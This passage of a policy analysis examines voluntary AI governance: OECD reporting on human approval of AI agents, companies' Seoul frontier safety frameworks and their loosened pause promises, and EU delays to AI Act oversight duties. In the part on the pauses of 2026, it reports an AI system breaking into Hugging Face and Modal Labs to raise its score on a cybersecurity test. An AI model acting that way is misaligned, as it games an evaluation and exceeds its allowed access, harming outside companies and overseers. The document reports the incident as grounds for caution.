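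Only eight of the 26 describe assessing the whole system in which an agent works, including its tools, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to. A model that only answers questions can do little by itself, but with access to a company's email and bank account it can pay an invoice. Testing only the model will therefore not show which of its actions need a person's approval. One of the eight is a firm with fewer than ten employees, which looks at each tool for "what it could do without human action", so a proper assessment does not seem to require a large compliance department.

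For *Putting agentic AI systems to work*, published in September 2026, the OECD interviewed practitioners about how people control agents. They came from 25 organisations in 11 countries, including leading developers, large companies and public bodies. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. They mostly used agents where someone could check the results and where mistakes were limited or reversible. Many let an agent work alone up to a set point, at which a person had to review or approve its work. Approval was common for irreversible actions, such as making a payment or deleting data, according to a Korean summary of the study, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026).

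UNESCO also used irreversibility as its threshold in paragraph 26. A company that lets software delete its customer records has its own obvious reason to want a person involved, so the overlap shouldn't be credited to UNESCO. The interviews therefore suggest that many organisations currently keep some human approval because it suits them. They don't show what those organisations would do if a competitor dropped its approvals and became much faster.

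The "none" result also comes from a small group that chose to take part and is probably more careful than average. The researchers approached 74 organisations and 25 took part, nine of them Japanese. A company whose agents run unsupervised has little reason to volunteer for an interview with the OECD.

### Who has reported

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new form by its launch, and the OECD (2026) published their names. Fewer than half had a report online by the end of November. The rest can still keep their pledge, since the OECD accepts reports all year and will include those that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

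The published reports give this picture for some of the leading developers:

| Developer | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026, by 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Apparently |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No, though it pledged to |
| Mistral AI | No | No, though it pledged to |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

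Anthropic filed a report although it was not on the list of pledges. Meta and xAI were not on the list either and have never filed. The main weakness of a voluntary framework as a minimum standard is that companies can choose not to report. If Meta or xAI had weaker oversight than the others, they would not have to disclose it. Nor can readers infer weak oversight from a missing report, because a company may decline to file only to avoid the legal work. Even among the 17 organisations that advised on the framework's development, fewer than half had reported by the time of Bogen and colleagues' study.

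Reporting also seems to depend on which government is promoting it. Japan started the Hiroshima process, and nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 were Japanese. No French organisation reported that year, but ten did in 2026, when France chaired the G7 and the OECD launched the new version in Paris. No organisation listed as British or Italian has reported in either year, although both countries belong to the G7.

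### What the framework is good for

Supporters of the framework point first to its effects inside companies. To fill in the form, somebody has to ask the security team, the lawyers and the product managers what they do, and may find that nobody is responsible for something. Bogen and colleagues think the process can help organisations clarify responsibilities, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also mentions that participants reported benefits for internal coordination.

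This is plausible, particularly for smaller companies with less mature procedures, but the benefit is limited. During the pilot of the new version, the OECD estimated that the questionnaire takes three to four hours, depending on how easily a company can gather the information. A company could discover while completing it that nobody has the authority to stop its agents. Deciding who should have that authority and giving that person the means to act would take much longer, and the OECD would not know whether the company had done so.

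Companies also value a common vocabulary. Paula Goldman, who leads ethics at the software company Salesforce, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that countries' differing definitions of risk and transparency are a major obstacle to using AI responsibly, and that companies need a common framework. She lists the possible erosion of meaningful human control among the new challenges. Salesforce has reported in both years and helped with the second version, so she is not a neutral judge. Still, a common vocabulary would help anyone who wants to hold companies to a minimum standard, because it is hard to show that a company has lowered its standard if every company describes its standard differently.

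If transparency were a competitive advantage, the framework would belong to the second game, in which each side does better when both keep their rules. A hospital choosing between two suppliers could read their reports and buy from the one with better controls. For this to work, customers have to know that the reports exist and be able to compare them. In the survey by Bogen and colleagues, about half of the 110 respondents, who all work on AI, knew of the framework but not in any detail. The researchers recruited them through professional networks and mailing lists, so awareness among ordinary buyers is probably lower.

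First-round reports were difficult to compare because thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information on particular models, and one concentrated on a single model. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, also found that the reports varied widely, which he attributed partly to the unstructured form. He also noted that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on their governance, which suggests that binding law may explain some of the practices they report under a voluntary code. The boxes in version 2.0 should make reports easier to compare, though less detailed.

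Companies may not want their reports to be too easy to compare. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, and the OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework* presents some of the results. According to Bogen and colleagues, the researchers met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports. Grades helped make the FATF's reviews effective. A company with poor controls has good reason to object to grades, but so does a company with good controls if it doubts that anyone can grade a 10-page report and a 60-page report fairly.

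Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies disclose whether an outsider has audited parts of their reports, who did it, when, and what the auditor found. The OECD now asks about independent tests of models, but not about audits of companies' answers. An audit of a single answer could be quite cheap. For example, an auditor could check whether a person had approved the last fifty payments that a company's agents made.

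### Could the reports reveal a loosening?

Companies' answers about human oversight cannot yet be compared over time. The first version of the framework did not ask about oversight, so the 2026 reports are the earliest that could provide a baseline. The first comparison will be possible when the same organisations report again in 2027. It will work only for companies that put their answers in the report itself, because answers on a linked page may disappear if the company later rewrites that page.

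Even then, the totals could hide a loosening of human oversight. If 24 of 26 organisations with agents reported some form of human approval one year, the share would be 92%. If four of them abandoned it the next year and stopped reporting to avoid saying so, the share would be 20 of 22, or 91%. Anyone looking for a loosening should therefore follow individual organisations from year to year and ask questions when a report is missing.

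Such a comparison might reveal that a company had loosened its controls if it did so carelessly or wasn't ashamed of it. A company determined to hide the change could leave its old answer in place, so the comparison would be much less likely to reveal it.

### What the reports could show about a government

The framework is meant to monitor how organisations that choose to implement the code are doing so, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Governments do not report under it as lawmakers, so if a parliament repealed a duty to have a person approve certain automated decisions, the repeal would not itself change the database.

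The reports could still show the effects of the repeal. Suppose twenty companies in a country describe their approval procedures every year, and fifteen drop these procedures in the year after the repeal, while companies in neighbouring countries keep theirs. That would be good evidence that the law, and not the companies' own interest or the Hiroshima code, had kept the procedures in place. If all twenty kept them, the law had probably made little difference. Either result would be useful to other governments considering a similar repeal.

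There are too few reports so far to link changes in companies' practices to national laws. The 35 reports from 2026 come from nine countries, four of which have only one report each. None come from the United Kingdom, which widened the scope for automated decisions in 2025. The companies are also very different in kind, and the largest sell in many countries, so a change in their practices would be hard to trace to any one country's law.

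In a debate about repealing the legal duty of human oversight, opponents of repeal would have the better argument, because companies report voluntarily and nobody has verified their reports. A minister could point out that most companies already report human oversight of their agents and conclude that the duty is superfluous. An opponent could use the same figures to answer that the duty adds little burden for those companies and exists for the others, including those that do not report.

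Governments could also give companies a stronger reason to report. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments treat a meaningful report as an advantage when they award contracts or funding. A ministry that buys AI software could go further and write the supplier's answers on human oversight into the contract. The questionnaire would supply the wording, but the restraint would come from the contract. The supplier would owe damages for breach if an answer were false, so *R* would no longer be trivial.

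Public bodies can also report as users of AI. RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, did so in 2026. None of the 60 reports comes from a benefits agency, but the agency in the housing benefit example could file one. It would have to describe who decided to deploy the software and which safeguards had to be in place. If it filed one report before the repeal and one after, a reader might see that an official no longer examines the refusals.

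## Have companies kept the Seoul commitments?

Unlike the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments had a deadline. Each company was to publish its frontier safety framework before the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, details of the thresholds for intolerable risk were also due by then.

A missed deadline is easy to prove, but no secretariat collects the frameworks or announces which companies are late, so research groups have tracked this instead.

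### Who published a framework?

Sixteen companies made the commitments in May 2024 and four joined later. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). They came from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's December 2025 edition lists the same twelve, so no company that missed the deadline had published a framework in the nine months between.

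Six signatories had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (China), Inflection AI (United States), Mistral AI (France) and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight failures, presumably because it includes IBM and Samsung.

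METR published the most recent full count in December 2025. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine leading developers, adds that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no published framework on 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral may have written one, because it signed an EU code of practice that requires companies to give the regulator such a document, but in Seoul it promised to publish its framework.

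xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It released the final version in August 2025, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out. Its Grok 4 model had come out the month before, with results on cyberattack tests that exceeded the limits in the draft. The final version no longer contained those limits.

The Seoul commitments probably led to some of the twelve frameworks, but not all of them. Anthropic published its own in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). METR studied three frameworks in August 2024, and seven months later there were twelve. The deadline is the simplest explanation for most of that growth, although some companies may have followed Anthropic's example or prepared for regulation. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, still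 had no frameworks in June 2026. This is only suggestive evidence that signing made a difference, because they may have declined to sign because they did not want to write a framework.

The deadline seems to have stopped motivating companies once it had passed. In the first game, *p* was close to 1 for a missing framework, because METR publishes the names of companies without one. But *R* must have been small, since the six companies preferred being on that list to writing a document that Cohere and Naver had managed to write without being giants.

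Membership of an industry association may have helped some companies keep their commitments. Sixteen companies made an earlier set of voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gives the six that belong to the Frontier Model Forum an average score of 74.4% and the other ten 40.7%. The forum publishes technical reports on how to carry out such commitments, but its members may also have more staff for this work.

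### Do the frameworks contain what the companies promised?

A company could publish a framework without keeping its promises about thresholds and halting. METR's December 2025 edition records which frameworks define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and which set conditions for halting deployment or development. The table combines these findings with two gradings, explained in the next part.

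| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade from Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% | C |
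| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% | Not graded |

Only six of the twelve frameworks contain all three elements, so 30% of the twenty signatories meet the standard. The standard is demanding, because the companies promised "not to develop or deploy" a model, and Amazon could argue that refusing to deploy one is enough. On that reading, eight companies (40%) qualify. These figures describe the end of 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its framework.

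For human oversight, it also matters which risks have a threshold. At the end of 2025, Meta and G42 covered weapons and cyberattacks but not loss of human control. Google DeepMind covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and Naver and xAI covered loss of control by name. Meta has since added provisions on loss of control. According to the Future of Life Institute, it has also promised to publish a description of how its models should behave, including that they should accept being shut down.

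### How good are the frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They took 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0 to 100%. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. Definite commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored each area, and others checked the results for consistency.

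The median score was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best passage on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised far more without writing any new commitments.

The frameworks did best on how a company decides whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. The Seoul commitments may have helped, because the companies promised explicit processes for such decisions. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk is too much in a way that outsiders could check, and many used words such as "severe" without saying what would count as severe. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

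These scores do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. For instance, no company promised in Seoul to appoint an executive risk officer or to have an internal audit department review its AI risks, but both count in the score. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmark is aspirational, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods. G42's third-place result deserves some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework.

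A company can also publish a good document but have poor practices. For example, xAI had promised to share the results of its safety tests, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers normally publish such results. Conversely, a company may do more than it is willing to promise in public.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, used a broader method. Seven experts used 37 indicators to grade companies in up to six areas, such as safety frameworks and governance, and the institute averaged their grades. The highest grade for safety frameworks was Anthropic's B−. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework, received a D−, the same as Alibaba, which never signed. Mistral, which also signed but published no framework, received an F.

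The experts could choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute has its own views; one indicator, for example, is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI ranked highest under two quite different methods, and no framework came close to satisfactory under either. The results for Meta and Google DeepMind differ, mainly because SaferAI graded only what the frameworks commit a company to do, and Google DeepMind's wording leaves it more discretion.

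When the institute asked how far they had got, Anthropic and Meta said they had put most of their frameworks fully into operation. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's were still in progress two years after Seoul. The institute cannot independently verify the companies' answers.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed their rules

A framework can restrain a company only if the company does not rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

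Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI still promises not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and to apply safeguards even during development if a model reaches a "Critical" level. But according to one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, the updated version allows OpenAI to adjust these requirements in response to what competitors do. OpenAI's Seoul commitment has no such exception. If a rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own when a minimum standard would be most useful.

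OpenAI also dropped a smaller commitment to have a team look for new categories of risk. It had included this in its original framework because it considered its list of risks almost certainly incomplete. Stelling and colleagues found no comparable process in any of the twelve frameworks they graded.

Google DeepMind made more changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. In version 2.0 it wrote that it "will" update a model's safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe enough. In version 3.0 it wrote that it "may" do so if it considers this necessary. Version 2.0 defined one threshold as AI that speeds up AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, while version 3.0 refers to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of the three internal councils that oversaw the framework with "appropriate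 governance function", which makes it harder for readers to tell who can stop a model.

The new version also allows Google DeepMind to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond that of competitors' models. Suppose five companies in turn each release a model that is 5% riskier than the most dangerous one already available. Each can call its own addition small, but together they raise the risk by about 28%, an increase none of them would have approved in one step.

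Google DeepMind's framework covers more risks than before, though its commitments about them are less precise. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with adding manipulation, misalignment and models used only internally, but the institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier promises to pause.

Google also caused a dispute in 2025 when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing the model's safety documentation. A group of British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which could embarrass Google but gave them no say in what it released.

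xAI weakened its wording in a similar way. In its February 2025 draft it committed itself to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In August it wrote that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications and "may" notify the authorities.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at Google DeepMind or xAI. They add that a company can simplify a public document while keeping its internal rules, and that some of the original commitments may have been badly designed. These are fair cautions about safety, but they do not show that the companies kept the Seoul commitments, which allowed a company to change course only if it published its reasons. Neither company appears to have done so.

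### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic had the strictest promise and changed it the most. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability.

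Anthropic had already loosened some details after Seoul. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would prompt further tests instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. It said that such abilities, at the level it had first set, did not require the stricter standard. Its version history shows that in May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders its next security standard had to protect against. It activated that standard the same month.

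The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in developing a very capable model, or if its safeguards are worse than those of its relevant competitors and it has strong evidence that all of them can show they have contained catastrophic risk. If a competitor merely adopts one better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

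Anthropic gives several reasons. Its tests were often too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. One company alone may be unable to put in place some of the safeguards it would eventually need, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report considers currently out of reach. Above all, Anthropic argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

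The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken a promise, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, because if every developer makes its caution depend on what the others do, they can all lower their standards together.

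Anthropic's argument essentially describes the second game, where reassurance about the others can be enough to keep a company from loosening its safeguards. But that reassurance is hard to get. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether its competitors' safeguards are strong enough, and frameworks with a median score of 18% are unlikely to provide it. The reviewer's worry is justified even in this more hopeful game, because if every company waits for reassurance, they will all loosen their safeguards.

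But a company in the first game would give the same explanation. The timing counts somewhat against Anthropic, which withdrew the promise before the promise had required it to stop anything. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, a pause that left the field to less careful developers, had not yet arisen. In its defence, it could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. It considered this but chose to revise the promise openly, which made the change easier to criticise.

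Anthropic also added measures that Google DeepMind and xAI did not. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and in certain cases outside experts must publicly review the report. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's board, has had the power to approve the choice of those experts. These measures make it easier to discover that Anthropic is taking a large risk, but they do not oblige it to stop. Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists a version 3.4.

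Whether the February 2026 change broke the Seoul commitments depends on how one reads them. Anthropic met the condition on changes by explaining the change at length. But its promise to stop in extreme cases did not depend on competitors, so the change is a breach on a strict reading. On a generous reading, the commitments fix only general outcomes, and Anthropic can say that it still provides all of them. The strict reading is probably closer to what the companies meant to convey in 2024, but the text also allows the generous one.

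### Did Seoul restrain any of these changes?

The companies weakened all these frameworks, but that meets only the first condition of the test for restraint, that somebody proposed a loosening. There is no public sign that a director, safety committee or trustee cited the Seoul commitments against any of the proposals, and the companies went ahead. In announcing its new policy, Anthropic names laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice as results of the movement it helped to start. It does not mention Seoul, either as an obstacle to the change or as a commitment it had to reconcile with the new policy.

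Someone may have raised the Seoul commitments in a private meeting and secured a milder version of the change. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and neither publishes its discussions. But a company that felt bound by a public promise to governments would normally explain why its new policy was compatible with that promise. Anthropic carefully explained the change in relation to its own earlier policy, which suggests that the earlier policy was the commitment it expected people to hold it to.

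### The pauses of 2026

In the same year, two of the companies that had weakened their promises to pause slowed down anyway. OpenAI paused training after an AI system broke into the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said OpenAI might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

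On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (see also ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

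Both decisions resemble what the companies promised in Seoul, but neither executive cited Seoul when explaining them. Altman cited a breach, and Amodei cited a higher standard that Anthropic had set for itself. The breach explains OpenAI's pause better than a two-year-old commitment does. Anthropic's values, its employees' concerns and its reputation after a year of publicised incidents are all plausible reasons for its decision.

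Anthropic's delay also weakens the argument it made in February. Amodei didn't make the delay conditional on a similar one by OpenAI or Google, so the company was willing to accept the disadvantage alone for at least six weeks. A defender of the new policy could reasonably reply that Anthropic had said in April that it remained free to pause at its own discretion, and that a short voluntary delay is very different from an open-ended one required by a rule. The delay shows that a company can act more cautiously after weakening its rules, but outsiders could not have predicted it from those rules, and competitors cannot count on another.

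Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, made a similar complaint about the companies' earlier slowdowns. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he called them a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of ad hoc decisions. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause. However, the Future of Life Institute notes that their support depends on several companies in several countries stopping together on terms that everyone can verify, and that none has committed to going first. The Seoul commitments tried to get each company to promise to stop regardless of the others, but by 2026 the leading companies were openly asking for a coordinated approach instead.

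### From companies to states

The Seoul commitments were much more effective at getting companies to publish something by a certain date than at limiting what they could later change. A legislature might behave differently, because repealing an oversight duty usually takes months and happens in public, where the opposition can quote the government's earlier promises. Anthropic's board could replace the company's policy without a public debate or a formal chance for customers or voters to object.

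States might also be easier to restrain because they have goals besides winning a race. A developer that falls six months behind may lose its investors. A country that keeps human review of benefit refusals while its neighbour abolishes it loses much less, if anything. But governments never made the Seoul commitments, so the companies' record can't show whether a government would honour a similar promise. Finding out requires looking at what happened when governments that had endorsed the OECD and UNESCO texts proposed to loosen their own laws.

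## Did the instruments restrain loosening in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

The EU and the UK both loosened legal requirements for human oversight after endorsing such oversight internationally. Every EU country belongs to UNESCO, and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit. In July 2026 the EU postponed its main requirement for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Since February 2026, British organisations have no longer needed a special justification to let software alone make many decisions about people. Britain now wants a new international agreement on human control.

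### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Some count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, credit scoring, border control or deciding who receives public benefits. Others are part of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices.

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system with a button or similar control. That person must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily. How much of this a provider must build in depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. The strictest rule covers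 remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities.

Article 26 covers the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

This is far more specific than the OECD's "capacity for human agency and oversight", but it doesn't require anyone to examine every decision. A benefits agency could let its software send out refusals as long as a trained official monitors and can reverse them. A claimant who wants a person to look at her own case has to rely on data protection law instead.

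### Sixteen more months

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as two bills, one on AI and one on data protection and related subjects. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) describes the AI bill as a response to difficulties in implementing the AI Act and to the regulatory burden on companies.

The duties for listed uses such as hiring were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The Commission wanted to start them once technical standards and other guidance were ready, or by December 2027 and August 2028 respectively at the latest. Legislators made those latest dates the fixed start dates. This gives companies certainty, but the duties will not begin earlier even if the standards are ready sooner.

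The bill met little opposition in the votes. Parliament's two lead committees approved their version by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*. Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the EU, where member states' governments vote, did so on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

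| Subject | Commission's proposal | Law adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Start of duties for hiring, credit, benefits and other listed uses | When support is ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Start of duties for AI in regulated products | When support is ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Wording of Article 14 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Registration of systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules | Abolish | Keep, with fewer details |
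| Companies' duty to train staff in AI | Replace with encouragement by governments | Keep a weaker duty, with no guaranteed level of knowledge |
| AI in machinery | Leave under the AI Act | Move to the machinery law, with corresponding requirements by 2 August 2028 |

The delay for listed uses is sixteen months, but its effects will last longer. A private company does not have to make a system comply with the high-risk rules if the same type and model was on the market before the duties began, unless it significantly changes the design. A firm that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling unchanged copies in 2031 without building in the means of oversight. The delay extends this exemption to another sixteen months of products. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems already in use, so the benefits agency could run its software without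 complying for almost four years after the duties were originally due to start.

Legislators also made it possible to limit Article 14 without rewording it. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already offer protection equal to that of certain AI Act duties, including Article 14, and those duties may then apply in a reduced form. The overall level of protection must not fall, and the power covers only AI in regulated products, not AI used in hiring or benefits. Whether this loosens oversight will depend on how strictly the Commission judges equivalence, since a product law that requires an emergency stop, for example, may not require anyone to understand the system's output.

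The EU strengthened supervision in other respects. It gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, powers to inspect premises and impose fines in cases involving certain systems built on general-purpose models. It also prohibited AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

### Was the delay a simplification?

Legislators argue in the regulation's recitals (the part of an EU law that gives the reasons for it) that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. They intended to help companies "without reducing the level of protection".

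The practical part of this argument is sound. Without a European standard, a provider can still build a stop button, but it will find it harder to know how much training an overseer needs or how clearly a screen must show that a result is uncertain. If a country also hasn't appointed an authority to supervise the rules, companies may spend money on paperwork that no one reviews.

Almost all political groups in the European Parliament criticised the proposals at first and warned against diluting hard-won protections to benefit large technology companies, according to Ermert's *Digital "Omnibus"*. But most members of the lead committees voted for the delay a few months later. They may have concluded that enforcing the duties without standards would be worse than waiting.

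The claim about the level of protection is harder to accept. A rejected job applicant has less protection in 2027 than she would have had under the original timetable, even if the final rules are just as strict. Late standards can justify delaying the duties, but not exempting products first sold during the delay for as long as their design stays the same.

### Did anyone invoke the instruments?

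None of the regulation's 47 recitals mentions the OECD Principles, the UNESCO Recommendation, the Hiroshima code or the Seoul commitments. Legislators refer instead to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, other EU laws and the missing standards.

The recitals do not record everything said in the negotiations, so a member may have quoted one of the four texts. Even if one did, this did not shorten the delay, because the legislators accepted the latest dates the Commission had proposed. Article 14's wording survived, but this is not evidence that the instruments had an effect, because the Commission had not proposed to change it.

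The register and the training duty are better candidates for soft-law influence, because legislators refused to go as far as the Commission wanted. Both concern oversight, since registration makes it easier for authorities to notice a provider that wrongly declares its hiring software harmless, and employees need training to oversee AI well. But a joint opinion delivered on 20 January 2026 is a more convincing explanation than soft law. In it, the European Data Protection Board, in which national data protection authorities sit, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, advised against abolishing either duty. Their opinion did not bind the legislators, but they had an official role in the procedure and made specific objections to individual clauses. They also voiced concern about postponing the high-risk rules, without success.

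### The EU's rule on automated decisions

The second bill would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. In contract and consent cases, people can still obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

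The Court of Justice of the EU treats this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bank therefore may not be able to avoid the rule by having an employee pass on the computer's output.

The Commission proposed to reverse the starting point of Article 22, so that it would list the circumstances in which fully automated decisions are allowed. It also proposed that such a decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. For example, a lender that automatically refuses small online loans would currently find it hard to call this necessary, because a clerk could assess the applications. Under the proposal, the lender could still argue that automation was necessary even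 though a clerk could do the work.

According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the Commission argued that the amendments would make compliance easier and the law clearer while keeping the core of the GDPR and the highest level of data protection. The amendments would indeed have kept the right to human intervention, and a lender may reasonably want to know whether it can automate a routine decision.

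European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, thought the effect would be much larger. Its position paper on the bill (EDRi, 2026) warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality. It also objected to wider grounds for refusing people access to the data held about them. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute which concluded that the bill would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

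The critics are right that a review on request is weaker oversight than having a person take part from the beginning. If a lender refuses 10,000 applications and 2% of the applicants ask for a review, an employee looks at 200 files. The other 9,800 applicants may have had no grounds for complaint, or may not have known that they could complain. How serious this weakness is depends largely on how many refusals the reviewers overturn. If they overturn half, many of the applicants who never asked were probably refused wrongly too.

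### Why did governments resist the change?

Member states' governments rejected the new structure of Article 22 early. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council compromise text that appeared to remove the structural changes. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* also described the proposal to weaken the article as no longer present.

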